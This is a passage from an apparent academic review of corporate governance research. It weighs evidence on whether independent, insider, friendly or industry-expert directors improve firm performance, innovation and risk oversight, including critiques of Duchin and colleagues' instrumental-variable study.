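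Firms' own choices before the rules weakly support the same conclusion. In 1996, independent directors held 62.3% of seats at firms with low information costs and 55.4% at firms with high ones. By 2005, when nearly every firm had to satisfy the rules, the gap had shrunk from 6.9 percentage points to 2.0. Even the 1996 gap is smaller than one would expect if the effects on performance were close to the estimates. Either most firms were choosing their boards badly, or information cost matters less than the second-stage estimates suggest.

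### Are the effects too large to believe?

Non-compliant firms raised their share of independent directors by about eleven percentage points more than compliant firms did. The estimated effect of a ten-point increase is therefore close to the entire difference in later performance between non-compliant and compliant firms with similar information costs. The method attributes all of that difference to the new directors, which is correct only if failing the audit committee rule in 2000 had no other connection to a firm's performance over the next five years.

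Another set of results in the draft makes the difficulty easier to see. Here Duchin and colleagues looked at whether independent directors gained a majority of the board, which was about 25 percentage points more likely at non-compliant firms. The method then attributes the whole difference in performance to the quarter of firms where control changed, so the estimated effect on each of them is about four times as large. A change to independent control seems to raise return on assets by 12 points at a low-cost firm and to more than double its Tobin's Q. At a high-cost firm, it seems to cut Q by nearly three-quarters and return on assets by 17 points. The average non-compliant firm had a return on assets of only 15.4% in 2000, so the change would wipe out all of its profit. (The draft describes the fall in Q as 131%, which is impossible, because it treats a change in a logarithm as a percentage.)

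It is hard to believe that part-time directors have this much influence. Such large gains also don't fit the model, because chief executives would have to value keeping insiders on the board more than doubling Q.

The share returns raise the same doubt. In the draft, easy-to-understand firms that had to comply returned 163% on average over the five years. If each ten-point increase in the proportion of independent directors added 88 percentage points, one seat on a board of ten would account for more than half of that return. The published figures are less extreme, but 3.8 points a year from one seat is still very large.

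A plain comparison of board changes and profits, without the first stage, gives an effect at low-cost firms about one-sixth as large, and it isn't statistically significant. Duchin and colleagues think this smaller figure is misleading, because firms that change their boards voluntarily often do so in response to their results. They could be right, but we would also expect this gap between the two estimates if non-compliant firms differed from the rest in ways unrelated to directors.

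### Were the forced firms comparable?

Compliant and non-compliant firms looked fairly similar in 2000 on the measures in the draft. Non-compliant firms had slightly higher profits and a Tobin's Q of 2.4, against 2.2 for compliant firms. Non-compliant firms were also worth about 60% more on average, at $13.4 billion against $8.4 billion, although a few giant companies could account for that difference.

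These firms did not have the higher information costs we would expect if they had avoided independent directors because outsiders would struggle to understand the business. More analysts covered them, and the analysts' forecasts were more accurate and closer together. Duchin and colleagues describe these differences as statistically insignificant, but their own figures show that the difference in forecast dispersion was significant. This is more consistent with chief executives protecting themselves than with boards designed for opaque businesses, although analysts' forecasts may miss whatever made insiders useful.

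The period, 2000 to 2005, is also a problem because it starts around the peak of the boom in technology shares. Companies that were overpriced in 2000 could lose much of their value whoever sat on their boards. This would explain the result only if, among firms that were equally hard to forecast, the non-compliant ones were more overpriced. That is possible, since the non-compliant group had a slightly higher Q. The published paper controls for industry and firm size, which should remove some of the problem.

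Reported profits could also fall without any change in the business, because a newly independent audit committee may insist on more cautious accounts. The stock exchanges had already begun to tighten their audit committee rules in 1999, as Tung notes, so some firms may have been adjusting before the study period began.

The most serious criticism comes from *The Trouble with Instruments* (Atanasov and Black, 2021), which re-examined three of the apparently strongest finance and accounting papers that use a sudden rule change in this way, including Duchin and colleagues'. Atanasov and Black kept only forced and unforced firms that had similar counterparts in the other group, and made the two groups alike on average in their other characteristics. Among these firms, failing to comply no longer significantly predicted a change in the board. Without a reliable first stage, the second stage cannot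 measure the effect of a forced change.

Atanasov and Black also found that the groups in all three papers had different trends, in performance or in other important characteristics, before the rule changes, so a later gap between them might have opened anyway. They report that the same problems affect other papers based on the same rule changes. Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas posted a reply to an earlier version of the paper in November 2015. Atanasov and Black cite the reply in their 2021 paper but still conclude that the method fails.

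Given this criticism, the experiment can't establish that independent directors do worse where information is costly, and its percentages aren't a sound basis for deciding how many insiders a particular board needs. The criticism doesn't show that independent directors do equally well everywhere.

Reforms elsewhere provide some evidence about independent directors in general. Dahya and McConnell studied Britain between 1989 and 1996, when the Cadbury Report called for at least three outside directors on every publicly traded company's board. Companies that added directors to meet this standard improved their operating performance, both in absolute terms and relative to similar firms. Calling for three outsiders is a much weaker demand than calling for a majority, so the result may reflect the value of having a few outsiders where there had been almost none.

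Fauver, Hung, Li and Taboada (2017) found that firm value rose after board reforms in 41 countries, but their methods have also been disputed. Baker, Larcker and Wang replied that most of the results lost statistical significance under methods designed to correct biases that arise when comparing reforms made at different times. Fauver, Li and colleagues responded in *Re-Examining Board Reforms and Firm Value* (2021). In a survey of research on boards, Masulis (2020) is more confident that independence and performance are causally linked, though he also sees major limitations in how researchers measure independence. All of this work concerns performance or value, and an average across firms can't show whether outsiders did worse at the firms they found hardest to understand.

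### What analysts' forecasts measure

Even a perfect experiment would answer this question only if the index measured how hard it is for directors to learn about a firm. Tung points out that directors have much better access to a firm than analysts have, so a board can easily get information that analysts can't. Ravina and Sapienza's finding that outside directors beat the market when trading their own companies' shares supports his point.

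Noise in forecasts as a measure of directors' information costs would probably make the true effect look smaller than it is. Tung is also concerned that management can influence the measure. Some companies give analysts more guidance about their earnings than others do, and a chief executive who is candid with analysts may also be candid with the board. The index would then partly separate open managements from secretive ones, and the result would mean that independent directors do badly when management withholds information from them. That would fit the friendly-board model, but the remedy might be to make management disclose more rather than to appoint more insiders.

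A firm can have unpredictable earnings and still be easy to understand. A copper mine's profits can swing with the price of copper, but a competent director could learn how the mine works fairly quickly. A software company with steady subscriptions may be easy to forecast even though its product has a security flaw that only a few engineers understand. The index would class information as costly at the mine but not at the software company, although the software company's risks are harder for a board to oversee.

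Duchin and colleagues were aware of part of this problem. They wanted to measure what insiders know and outsiders don't, rather than uncertainty that everyone shares, so they avoided share price volatility, which earlier researchers had used. Forecast errors have the same weakness to some extent, because the mine's managers can't predict the price of copper either.

Other measures of information show a different pattern, and whether information makes independent directors more useful or less necessary seems to depend on who has it. *Board Structure and Price Informativeness* (Ferreira, Ferreira and Raposo, 2008) measured how much of investors' private information a firm's share price reflected. Firms with more informative prices had less independent boards, and this held when each firm was compared with itself over time. Gordon argues that informative prices make outside directors' work easier,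 and if that were their only effect, one might expect these firms to have more outside directors. One possible explanation is that well-informed investors already discipline management through the share price, so shareholders have less need for a strict board.

### Who took the new seats?

The rules defined independence by employment, money and family. A firm could still appoint the chief executive's old colleague or university friend, and many seem to have done so. In *Friendly directors and the cost of regulatory compliance*, Wintoki and Xi (2019) studied American companies between 2000 and 2010. They called an independent director friendly if the director and the chief executive had belonged to the same organisation at the same time, such as an employer, university, military service or club.

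At firms without a majority of outsiders on their boards in 2003, the share of friendly directors doubled from about 6% in 2000 to just over 12% in 2010. At firms that already had a majority, it stayed at around 9%. Wintoki and Xi then paired each firm that lacked a majority with one that had a majority and was similar in size, profitability, research spending and chief executive's age. The share still rose by over four percentage points more at the firms that had lacked a majority. This difference was larger at small and young firms and at firms with few analysts, where they expected monitoring by outsiders to be hardest.

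They also tested two innocent explanations. One was that non-compliant firms had few potential directors nearby, but these firms averaged about as many other companies within 60 miles as compliant firms did (248 against 245). The other was that the sudden demand for independent directors brought in people who happened to know chief executives. If so, it shouldn't have mattered who nominated a director, but new directors were more likely to be friendly if the chief executive had nominated them.

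Wintoki and Xi see this as a sensible adjustment in which firms that needed insiders' knowledge, but could no longer fill the board with insiders, chose outsiders the chief executive would confide in. Profitability did not measurably fall at the non-compliant firms that added friendly directors. However, the margin of error includes a loss of about 0.7 points of return on assets from a typical six-point increase in their share, relative to compliant firms that made the same change. Among firms that had complied all along, a higher share of friendly directors went with slightly lower profits, though the statistical evidence was weak.

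These findings are hard to reconcile with the large losses that Duchin and colleagues estimated. Wintoki and Xi assume that monitoring was costly at non-compliant firms, yet they find no general fall in profitability at those firms after the rules. They suggest that friendly directors may have limited the damage, but the damage may also have been smaller to begin with. The two results don't directly contradict each other, because the studies define non-compliance differently and Wintoki and Xi include many more small firms.

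An earlier study by Wintoki gives some separate support to the idea of costly monitoring. It found that share prices reacted worse at small, young, growing and research-intensive firms while Congress was debating and passing the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Investors may have expected independent directors to do less good at these firms. But the Act also brought expensive new audit requirements, which would burden a small company more than a large one.

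Wintoki and Xi found some evidence that, at firms where monitoring was costly, chief executives with more friendly directors received more cash pay and were less likely to lose their jobs over poor performance. Oversight apparently weakened even though profits did not fall, so the profit result offers little reassurance to anyone concerned about risk.

Hwang and Kim, whose study Tung describes, found something similar about pay at the 100 largest American companies between 1996 and 2005. Having a majority of formally independent directors made no detectable difference to the chief executive's pay, which averaged $12.8 million. Pay was $3.3 million lower where a majority were also socially independent. Hwang and Kim counted a director as socially dependent if he or she shared at least two background ties with the chief executive, such as having worked in the same industry. Industry experience,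 which would help a director understand the business, therefore also counts against the director's independence.

In *Corporate Governance Responses to Director Rule Changes*, written for the US Treasury's Office of Financial Research, Kay and Vojtech (2015) studied how companies rearranged their other controls. Their study supports a sceptical view of what the rules achieved. They sorted firms by how many of the four new board and committee requirements each had failed to meet, and treated those that needed at least two changes as the most affected. Their data cover more small companies than most earlier studies.

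The affected firms did not pay their chief executives less or dismiss them more often than other firms, and their shares did not outperform. Their directors came to hold more seats on other companies' boards, which may bring in useful experience but leaves less time to learn about the firm. Kay and Vojtech conclude that companies had been using a mix of controls and changed the mix when the rules fixed one part of it. Their results are averages, so some firms may have gained while others lost.

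Two of the changes Kay and Vojtech found matter for risk. Relative to other firms, chief executives' shareholdings fell by 0.7 percentage points, or about 5%, and debt rose by about one percentage point, or about 7% for the average affected firm. They suggest that independent boards may have made borrowing cheaper. Economists often regard debt as discipline, because a manager who must pay interest has less money to waste. But a company with more debt is also more likely to fail after a bad year, so a rule meant to strengthen oversight may have left some firms a little more fragile.

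## Do research-intensive firms gain from having more insiders on the board?

If outside directors struggle to learn about a firm, the simplest remedy is to put more of its executives on the board. The case for this should be strongest at firms that spend heavily on research and development (R&D), where the people running the projects know a great deal that nobody else does. The evidence suggests that having a few able insiders with good career prospects elsewhere on the board is associated with higher share value at these firms. The evidence that research-intensive firms gain from having more insiders of any kind is much weaker, and there is hardly any evidence on safety.

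### Insiders who want the top job

Inside directors report to the chief executive, but in the model in *Determinants of Board Size and Composition* (Raheja, 2005), the outside directors can also reward an insider for speaking up about a bad project. The outside directors help choose the next chief executive, and an insider who tells them the truth about a project improves her chance of getting the job.

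Suppose the head of research knows that a project will lose money, but she would get $1 million in bonuses and prestige if it went ahead. If she values the top job at $20 million, she will speak up when doing so raises her chance of getting it by more than five percentage points. She gains little by talking if she is the only plausible successor, because the job is hers anyway. If three colleagues on the board could expose the project and take the credit, she has more to gain by talking first, so having more insiders on the board makes her more likely to speak up.

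More insiders also mean more votes for projects that benefit insiders. A firm can add outsiders to balance them, but Raheja assumes that a larger group of outsiders finds it harder to coordinate, which makes it harder for them to get information. In the model, investigating takes outsiders too much effort unless an insider gives them information to start from. The best mix depends on the firm. Vanderbilt University's *Three years into Sarbanes-Oxley, Vanderbilt professor cautions it may worsen board performance* (2005) reported Raheja's warning that the high share of outsiders required by the new American rules could badly damage some types of company.

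The model depends on outside directors controlling who becomes the next chief executive, which they don't at a firm whose founder holds most of the votes. The prospect of promotion also gives insiders more reason to expose a rival's mistakes than to admit their own. The person who knows most about a hazard is often responsible for it, and a head of research who reveals a danger in her own laboratory may lose her chance at the top job.

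### When insiders should control the board

In *A Theory of Board Control and Size*, Harris and Raviv (2005; final version 2008) asked instead whether shareholders should want insiders or outsiders to control the board. Control means the right to make a decision or to let the other group make it.

In this model, the best size for a project is the sum of two numbers. Insiders learn one in their daily work. Outsiders can learn the other by working out how their general expertise applies to the firm, but this takes effort and may fail. As in the friendly-board model, insiders want a project somewhat larger than the best size, advice conveys only a rough range, and shareholders' loss is the square of the gap between the chosen size and the best one.

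In this model, each outsider decides how hard to work to learn the missing number. Once one outsider learns it, all of them can use it, so each is tempted to leave the work to the others. As the board adds outsiders, each one makes less effort.

Suppose the insiders' number can fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the outsiders' number anywhere between 0 and 0.3, and insiders want the project to be too big by 0.01. Harris and Raviv's formulas then give these expected losses to shareholders:

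| Who controls the board | Loss if outsiders have learned their number | Loss if they have not |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders | 0.0018 | 0.0076 |
| Insiders | 0.0010 | 0.0076 |

If outsiders have learned nothing, they let the insiders decide, so it makes no difference who controls the board. If they have learned their number, they keep about 45% of decisions when they are in control. This removes the insiders' small bias, but the outsiders lose more than they gain because they know the other number only roughly. Insiders in control keep about 96% of decisions and do better.

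The table also shows that outsiders add slightly more value by learning when insiders are in control (0.0066 against 0.0058). Outsiders therefore have more reason to study the firm in that case, even though they have less power over it.

These results depend on the bias being small. If insiders want a project that is 0.4 too big, shareholders expect to lose about 0.17 under insider control and no more than 0.09 under outsider control. Harris and Raviv find that outsiders should also control the board when the bias is small but the two sides' information matters about equally. Their general result in favour of insiders applies when insiders' information is more than six times as important as outsiders' (in the example it is a little over three times as important, and shareholders already do better under insider control). They expect high-tech start-ups to meet this condition and to have boards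 with few outsiders.

When insiders know that much more, outsiders who control the board will always let them decide, so shareholders gain very little by taking control away from the outsiders. In the example, shareholders lose more when outsiders know enough to trust their own judgment but still too little to decide correctly.

Giving insiders control also removes the outsiders' veto, which can be useful even when the outsiders know nothing about the projects. Harris and Raviv describe an experiment by Gillette and co-authors in which insiders wanted every project to go ahead, while outsiders couldn't tell good projects from bad but could block them. The average project lost money. In theory, such a board could either block every project or accept only the good ones, and in the experiment it nearly always accepted only the good ones. Harris and Raviv agree that outsiders should have control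 in this case, but they think the veto would be useless if the average project were good, because everyone would approve everything. A veto held by uninformed directors is therefore most useful when they have good reason to presume that a project is harmful until someone shows otherwise.

### Which insiders go with higher firm value?

Coles, Daniel and Naveen (2007), in *Boards*, tested the idea directly by relating the share of insiders to Tobin's Q. They report "some evidence" that R&D-intensive firms have a higher proportion of insiders on their boards and that Q rises with that proportion at these firms. This is consistent with both models and with Duchin and colleagues' result on firms that outsiders find hard to understand.

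Research-intensive firms differ from complex ones, however. Coles and colleagues found that Q rises with board size at complex firms, and that the number of outside directors accounts for this. A company with many divisions may want more outsiders for their advice, while one that depends on a laboratory may want the people who run the laboratory on its board.

These are correlations, so they don't show that appointing another executive would raise a firm's value. In *The Determinants of Board Structure* (2005), Linck and colleagues examined nearly 7,000 firms between 1990 and 2004 and concluded that firms choose their boards based on the costs and benefits of monitoring and advising. A company with an exceptional research team, for example, might have a high share price and also want its chief scientist on the board.

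Insiders also differ from one another. Masulis and Mobbs, in *Are All Inside Directors the Same?*, studied executives other than the chief executive who sat on their own firm's board, and singled out those who were also independent directors of another company. They argue that these executives have shown ability that other firms value, have reputations to protect, and could find jobs elsewhere if the chief executive turned against them. Such executives should therefore be more willing to tell the outside directors what they know. Almost half of the firms had at least one inside director besides the chief executive, but only a tenth of these insiders held an outside directorship.

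Firms with such an insider had operating performance 1.32 percentage points higher than firms that had only other insiders, and a market-to-book ratio 8.8% higher. (The market-to-book ratio compares a firm's market value with its value in the accounts, much as Tobin's Q does.) In a 2008 draft, Masulis and Mobbs also looked separately at firms where directors most needed to understand the technology, which they identified by R&D, capital spending and industry. The advantage in operating performance was larger at these firms, at 2.25 points. At firms with high R&D, ordinary insiders were also associated with a higher market-to-book ratio, but about half as strongly, and they had no detectable link with operating performance. This gives some support to the result of Coles and colleagues, though it suggests that a firm should care more about who its insiders are than how many it has.

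Masulis and Mobbs tried to rule out other explanations. They accounted for firms' choice of whether to have insiders on the board, compared each firm with itself over time, and found no sign that good past performance led firms to have more of these directors. Share prices rose when an insider took a first outside directorship and fell when an insider who held one left. Prices also fell when an insider took a third directorship, perhaps because investors thought the executive was becoming too busy.

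Talent is the obvious alternative explanation, since other companies presumably invite executives who are doing well to join their boards. The 2008 draft reports that these insiders were already associated with better operating performance before they received their outside seats. Masulis and Mobbs think the outside seat also gives an executive stronger incentives. The market-to-book ratio rises after the first appointment, which fits their view but would also fit investors learning that the executive was good. A firm can't get the same result by adding a mediocre executive to its board, and finding that executive a seat elsewhere may not work either.

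Some evidence supports Raheja's idea that succession matters. In a 2010 study that Masulis and Mobbs describe, Mobbs found that insiders with outside directorships were more likely than other insiders to become chief executive, and that boards which included them had more bargaining power over the current chief executive. Firms also seem to value these insiders. Between 2001 and 2006, as companies adapted to the new independence rules, the share of firms with other insiders on the board fell significantly, but the share with insiders who held outside directorships did not.

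### Monitoring and innovation

Boards can also affect how much research a firm does and how adventurous that research is. Faleye, Hoitash and Hoitash (2011), in *The costs of intense board monitoring*, studied companies in the S&P 1500, an index of large, mid-sized and small American firms, from 1998 to 2006. They called a board monitoring-intensive if most of its independent directors sat on at least two of the three main monitoring committees (audit, pay and nominations).

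These boards were better monitors. They were more likely to replace the chief executive after weak results, they paid less excess compensation, and their firms manipulated reported earnings less. But Faleye and colleagues found that their firms also made worse acquisitions, spent less on R&D, produced lower-quality patents and had a lower Tobin's Q overall. An earlier draft, *Killing the Goose that Lays the Golden Egg?* (2009), estimated the loss in firm value at about 2 percentage points for firms that needed little advice and about 12 points for those that needed a lot.

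Faleye and colleagues suggest that a chief executive who sees the board as a threat will avoid experiments that might fail. A simpler explanation is that committee work leaves directors less time for strategy. That work has grown. At a sample of 40 large companies, the three committees met an average of 12 times in 2000 and 19 times in 2011, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Trouble With Too Much Board Oversight*. The share of S&P 1500 firms with monitoring-intensive boards rose from 48% in 2000 to 65% in 2004, and was 61% in 2011.

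If the problem is directors' lack of time, a firm could solve it without insiders by appointing more independent directors and spreading the committee work among them, which is one of the remedies the 2009 draft proposes. The study also doesn't use a change that firms were forced to make, so the cause may run the other way, with a board monitoring more closely because it sees the firm's strategy going wrong. Faleye and colleagues adjusted for this statistically, but the adjustments may not remove the problem entirely.

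Balsmeier, Fleming and Manso (2017), in *Independent boards and innovation*, used changes in regulation and found that firms that moved to independent boards obtained more patents and received more total citations to them. The firms also moved towards familiar, crowded areas of technology, and most of the extra citations went to incremental patents that each received a moderate number. The firms became more productive without producing many more of the very highly cited patents that would indicate breakthroughs. These results therefore do not necessarily contradict the finding that close monitoring harms innovation.

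Both results could therefore be true. An independent board may make managers account for their research budgets, and managers may respond with a steady supply of modest inventions. The two groups also measured different things, since a board can have an independent majority without giving most of its independent directors heavy committee work. Balsmeier and colleagues have the better design for a causal claim. However, their study relies on the same American reforms as the study by Duchin and colleagues, so Atanasov and Black's doubts about whether the affected firms were comparable with the others also call for caution here.

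Masoud and Skaggs (2024), in *The Impact of Executive Board Member Characteristics on Firm Innovation*, studied executives on the boards of 300 American companies in three research-intensive industries over six years. Having more executives on the board was associated with less innovation, which suggests that insiders as a group may not help such firms. The relationship was weaker where the executives worked in R&D or had been with the firm for a long time. This is only a correlation, but it makes sense that a head of research and a head of sales would bring different knowledge to a decision about a laboratory.

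### Friends among the outsiders

A firm may be able to get more information to its board without adding insiders, if the chief executive trusts some of the outside directors. Kang, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Friendly Boards and Innovation*, called a board friendly if at least one director was connected to the chief executive through education or activities outside work, such as a club. With R&D spending held constant, firms with one connected outside director produced 7.5% more patents than firms with none, and those patents received 10.4% more citations. For a typical firm, that is about half a patent and four citations. The difference was larger at firms with several connected directors and at firms that needed more advice, including those that spent heavily on R&D. Among firms that needed a lot of advice, those with friendly boards also had a higher Q.

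Kang and colleagues compared similar firms with and without friendly boards, and each firm with itself over time. Because innovative firms might choose friendly directors, they also predicted a board's friendliness from how well connected chief executives and directors were at other nearby companies, excluding companies in the same industry or in innovative industries. The result held. The test is clever but not conclusive, because a region with a strong university, for example, could produce both well-connected business people and good inventors.

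They also accept that they can't fully separate the effect of better advice from that of weaker monitoring, since a chief executive might take more risks simply because her friends won't dismiss her. They think advice explains more of the result, partly because firms got more patents from the same R&D budget and partly because connected directors were more likely to sit on advisory committees than on monitoring ones.

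Directors who had worked with the chief executive made no detectable difference to innovation. Of the connected directors, they are the most likely to know how she runs a business, so if knowledge were what mattered, one would expect them to have an effect. Trust seems a better explanation, since Kang and colleagues suggest that former colleagues may still be rivals.

The connected directors in this study could also meet the formal definition of independence, which helps to explain how both friendly and independent boards can be associated with more patents. *The bright side of co‐opted boards* reports a similar pattern for co-opted directors, who joined the board after the chief executive took office and may feel loyal to her for that reason. At a typical firm, one more co-opted director was associated with 0.19 more patents a year, and the co-opted directors who were formally independent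 accounted for most of the effect. Wintoki and Xi found that many firms responded to the new rules by appointing independent directors whom the chief executive already knew, so some of the patents that followed the reforms may have resulted more from friendship than from tougher oversight.

The best evidence that outsiders can improve a firm's research comes from their links with other companies. *Board Networks and Corporate Innovation* reports that well-connected boards increase the amount and quality of innovation, especially at firms that need more advice. The researchers studied what happened when directors died or retired, since these events break a board's connections for reasons that usually have little to do with the firm's research prospects. Deaths are more convincing evidence than retirements, because a director can choose to retire when a firm's future looks poor. The findings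 support adding well-connected outsiders, but they don't show that those outsiders understood the firm's own projects as well as its executives did.

### What patents and Q leave out

Patents are no better than Tobin's Q as a measure of safety. A company can patent a new drug and collect many citations before anyone discovers that the drug damages the heart. If its directors had stopped the trial after a worrying result, they would have prevented the harm and reduced the patent count. A board may therefore be doing its job well even when its firm produces fewer patents.

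The firms that Balsmeier and colleagues studied moved into familiar technology, which lowers the risk to investors that a project comes to nothing. Such cautious research can still endanger other people. A highly speculative project in pure mathematics poses no danger to anyone, while a factory can poison a river using a familiar process.

A few results bear more directly on risk oversight. Masulis and Mobbs found that firms whose insiders held outside directorships were less likely to have to correct overstated earnings. Earnings manipulation was also lower under intensive monitoring. Together, these results suggest that both kinds of director may make it harder for management to hide bad news, at least about finances.

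Studies of firm stability give mixed support for having insiders on the board. Masulis and Mobbs cite a 2004 study in which Adams and co-authors linked a lack of insiders besides the chief executive to a more powerful chief executive and more variable performance. But Harris and Raviv cite Graham and Narasimhan's finding that companies with insider-dominated boards were less likely to survive the Great Depression. Both findings could hold if a chief executive needs some well-informed colleagues on the board, but not enough to outvote the other directors. Both are correlations, and they concern danger to the company rather than to the people it might harm.

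## Can independent directors with industry experience supply the missing knowledge?

A firm that wants a knowledgeable board can appoint directors who have run similar businesses elsewhere and have no obligations to the chief executive, rather than relying on its own executives. These directors seem better than other independent directors at restraining doubtful accounting, and investors seem to value them. But they still learn what is happening inside the firm mainly from management, and a career in one industry creates loyalties that the independence rules largely don't cover.

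Companies already look for directors with industry experience. Glass Lewis, a firm that advises investors, reviewed company filings for *Assessing Skills and Experience on US Boards* (2026) and listed core-industry experience among the most common director skills at the largest American companies.

### How experience lowers the information cost

A new director of a drug company has to learn how trials work, what regulators require and which figures in a progress report matter. Someone who used to run trials at another company already knows this, so she can spend her time on the firm's own projects. She can also check the company's reports against knowledge that didn't come from management and that management can't withhold. If similar trials usually lose a fifth of their patients and the company reports losing 2% in its own trial, she will want to know why.

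Directors' experience may also make a chief executive more willing to share information. In the friendly-board model, she shares it to get advice, so she will tolerate a more independent board if its advice is worth more. In the factory example with b = 10 and g = 0.05, she informed boards with independence of up to 0.42. Suppose more experienced directors can resolve twice as wide a range of uncertainty, from 0 to 2 instead of 0 to 1. The same method then gives σM² = 0.333 and σε² = 0.033, and she informs boards with independence of up to about 0.90. Shareholders could then have a nearly fully independent board that she would still inform.

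The theoretical paper *Expertise, Structure, and Reputation of Corporate Boards*, however, concludes that directors' expertise can harm shareholders even when the directors want only to maximise the firm's value. It recommends directors who are biased against the manager, especially when those directors are highly expert.

### Does experience improve monitoring?

Wang, Xie and Zhu (2015), in *Industry Expertise of Independent Directors and Board Monitoring*, tested whether independent directors with industry experience are "expert monitors", who understand the business and catch what others miss. The alternative was that they are "compromised monitors", who go easy on management because they have friends in common with it and sympathise with its difficulties.

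In their main test, Wang and colleagues examined accruals, which are gaps between reported profit and cash flow. One arises, for example, when a firm records a sale before the customer pays. Unusually large accruals can indicate that managers are manipulating profits. The sample covers 445 S&P 500 companies between 2000 and 2007, excluding financial firms and utilities. Wang and colleagues counted an independent director as experienced if he or she had been a director or executive of another firm in the same broad industry, and about a quarter of the independent directors qualified.

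The results suggest that industry experience makes directors better monitors. An increase in the share of experienced directors on the audit committee from zero to 40% was associated with a fall in unusual accruals of about 1.3% of the firm's assets, against an average of 5%. The chance that the firm was deliberately misreporting its profits was also lower by 1.6 percentage points, against an average of 8.4%, though the statistical evidence for this was weak. Experience on the board as a whole had no reliable effect, so experienced directors apparently need to sit on the audit committee to make a difference.

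The accruals test compares each firm with itself over time, which removes permanent differences between firms. But a firm that is already cleaning up its accounts might recruit experienced directors as part of the effort. To address this, Wang and colleagues predicted a committee's experience from the number of nearby companies in related lines of business, which might supply directors. That number predicted experience only weakly (a t-statistic of 1.8, where researchers usually want more than 3). The estimated effect on accruals also became about five times as large, which is more likely to reflect an unreliable method than a benefit the first test missed.

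In the accruals test, firms with directors who had worked in the industry within the past ten years had smaller unusual accruals, while older experience made no detectable difference. Experience in accounting and finance jobs had about twice the effect of other industry experience. Wang and colleagues report that the benefit was concentrated at firms with volatile share prices, which they take as a sign that outsiders know little about the firm. The estimated effect was more than twice as large at these firms, but the margins of error are wide enough that the difference could be due to chance.

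They also found signs of tougher monitoring of pay. If half the independent directors on the pay committee had industry experience rather than none, the chief executive's pay was about 11% lower. Their figures hardly support their other claim, that boards with more of these directors were more willing to dismiss a chief executive for poor results. The sample contains only 70 forced departures, and the link between profits and dismissal was almost equally strong whether boards had more or fewer such directors.

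Managers can also make profits look better by changing how the business operates, for example by cutting research to reach a target. Experienced directors had no detectable effect on this practice. Wang and colleagues suggest that audit committees worry less about it because it breaks no accounting rule. Cutting safety spending to reach a profit target may not break an accounting rule either, so better policing of the accounts offers only limited reassurance about risk.

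*Industry Expertise of Independent Directors and Firm Misconduct* (2026) covers a wider range of wrongdoing, using 24,456 annual observations of listed Chinese companies from 2003 to 2023. Companies that had an independent director with industry experience had about 0.06 fewer recorded violations a year, roughly 10% of the average of 0.59. The effect appeared mainly at companies with poor disclosure, weak internal controls and few analysts following them. Duchin and colleagues found that independent directors did worst at firms that analysts struggled to understand, so industry experience may make up for part of that disadvantage.

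This evidence bears more directly on risk than most research on boards does, but the study counts only violations that regulators punished or the company announced. A director who helped a firm avoid detection would look the same as one who prevented the offence. The sample also leaves out companies that the stock exchanges had flagged for financial or other trouble, where the worst misconduct may have occurred.

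### Does experience improve advice?

The evidence on advice mostly concerns shareholder value. In *Industry Expertise on Corporate Boards*, Faleye, Hoitash and Hoitash (2012) studied 1,528 American firms between 2000 and 2009. Firms with an industry expert among their independent directors were worth 4.6% more. They also spent more on R&D and had more patents and patent citations. According to the Chinese study, the version published in 2018 found that these firms obtained more patents for a given R&D budget.

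Directors' expertise in their firm's own industry made no difference to how well its acquisitions turned out. Wang and colleagues studied 762 takeovers and looked instead at directors' experience in the target's industry. When a company with no such experience on its board bought a firm in another industry, its shares did about two percentage points worse than when it bought a firm in its own industry. This gap almost disappeared for companies where half the independent directors had worked in the target's industry. These directors may have blocked bad deals or helped management find better ones, and Wang and colleagues accept that the result could reflect advice rather than monitoring.

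Valuable and innovative companies may also find it easier to attract experts. *Is Director Industry Experience Valuable?* partly addresses this problem by examining the deaths of 200 outside directors, who held 280 board seats. Share prices reacted more negatively when the director who died had industry experience. However, the result shows only what experienced directors were worth to the firms that had chosen them, and another firm might gain less from the same person.

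American antitrust law prevents a company from appointing directors from its product-market competitors. Dass, Kini and colleagues (2014), in *Do Directors from Related Industries Help Bridge the Information Gap?*, therefore studied directors from the industries that supply a firm or buy from it. After correcting statistically for how firms choose their boards, they found that firms with these directors had higher Tobin's Q and return on assets, and that the benefits were much larger at firms with severe information problems. Firms with these directors also coped better with industry shocks and turned their spending back into cash faster.

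A car maker's board might learn from a steel executive that steel prices are about to rise, which would improve its planning and make it harder for management to blame a bad year on suppliers. So these gains could come from advising or monitoring. *Directors’ Informational Role in Corporate Voluntary Disclosure* separates the two better. Firms with more directors from related industries issued more accurate forecasts, even where those directors were unlikely to be monitoring management. This is good evidence that they supply useful information about the world outside the firm.

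Specialist directors contribute partly through their contacts. *How Scientists on Corporate Boards Drive Innovation by Bridging Research and Development* (Masulis and Yao, 2025) reports that firms with scientists on their boards were more successful at recruiting and keeping inventors from those scientists' professional networks. A scientist can help a firm in this way without understanding its current projects particularly well.

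Better advice may come with gentler monitoring. Faleye and colleagues found that, with industry experts on the board, a chief executive's job depended less on the firm's results. These chief executives also received more of their pay in share options and less in cash. Faleye and colleagues see this as deliberate encouragement of innovation, but a compromised monitor would also be slow to dismiss a friend. (At banks, *Does Independent Industry Expertise Improve Board Effectiveness?* reports the reverse, with financial expertise making forced departures more likely.)

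Even the favourable explanation should worry someone who cares about risk. Share options gain value when the share price rises, but their value can't fall below zero, so they encourage bold projects. Patience with failure is sensible when a failed project costs the firm only its research budget, but much less so when the failure could injure people outside the firm.

### Good questions and missing facts

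The clearest evidence about what expertise does in the boardroom comes from cybersecurity and concerns risk rather than share value. Cybersecurity is a specialism rather than an industry, but knowledge of it, like industry experience, is useful at many firms and doesn't include facts specific to any one firm. For *Inexpert Supervision*, Lowry, Vance and Vance (2026) interviewed 20 directors, five with cybersecurity expertise, and 18 security executives and consultants who work with boards.

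Directors without security expertise took the subject seriously. They received regular reports and asked questions, but the specialists said many of the questions were very general or prompted by an attack in the news. One head of security gave the board a list of questions to ask. Directors with expertise could follow up because they understood the first answer well enough to see what it left out.

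Lowry and colleagues recorded directors' views on whether expertise made a substantial difference to questioning. All five expert directors thought it did, compared with three of the 13 other directors. Experts have an obvious reason to think expertise matters. Twelve of 13 executives and consultants agreed with them, but these executives and consultants are specialists too.

Directors with expertise were also more suspicious. Four of the five were concerned that heads of security filter reports to the board to make themselves or their bosses look better, while most directors without expertise weren't. When Lowry and colleagues asked another 33 heads of security what share of their peers do this, the median answer was 40%.

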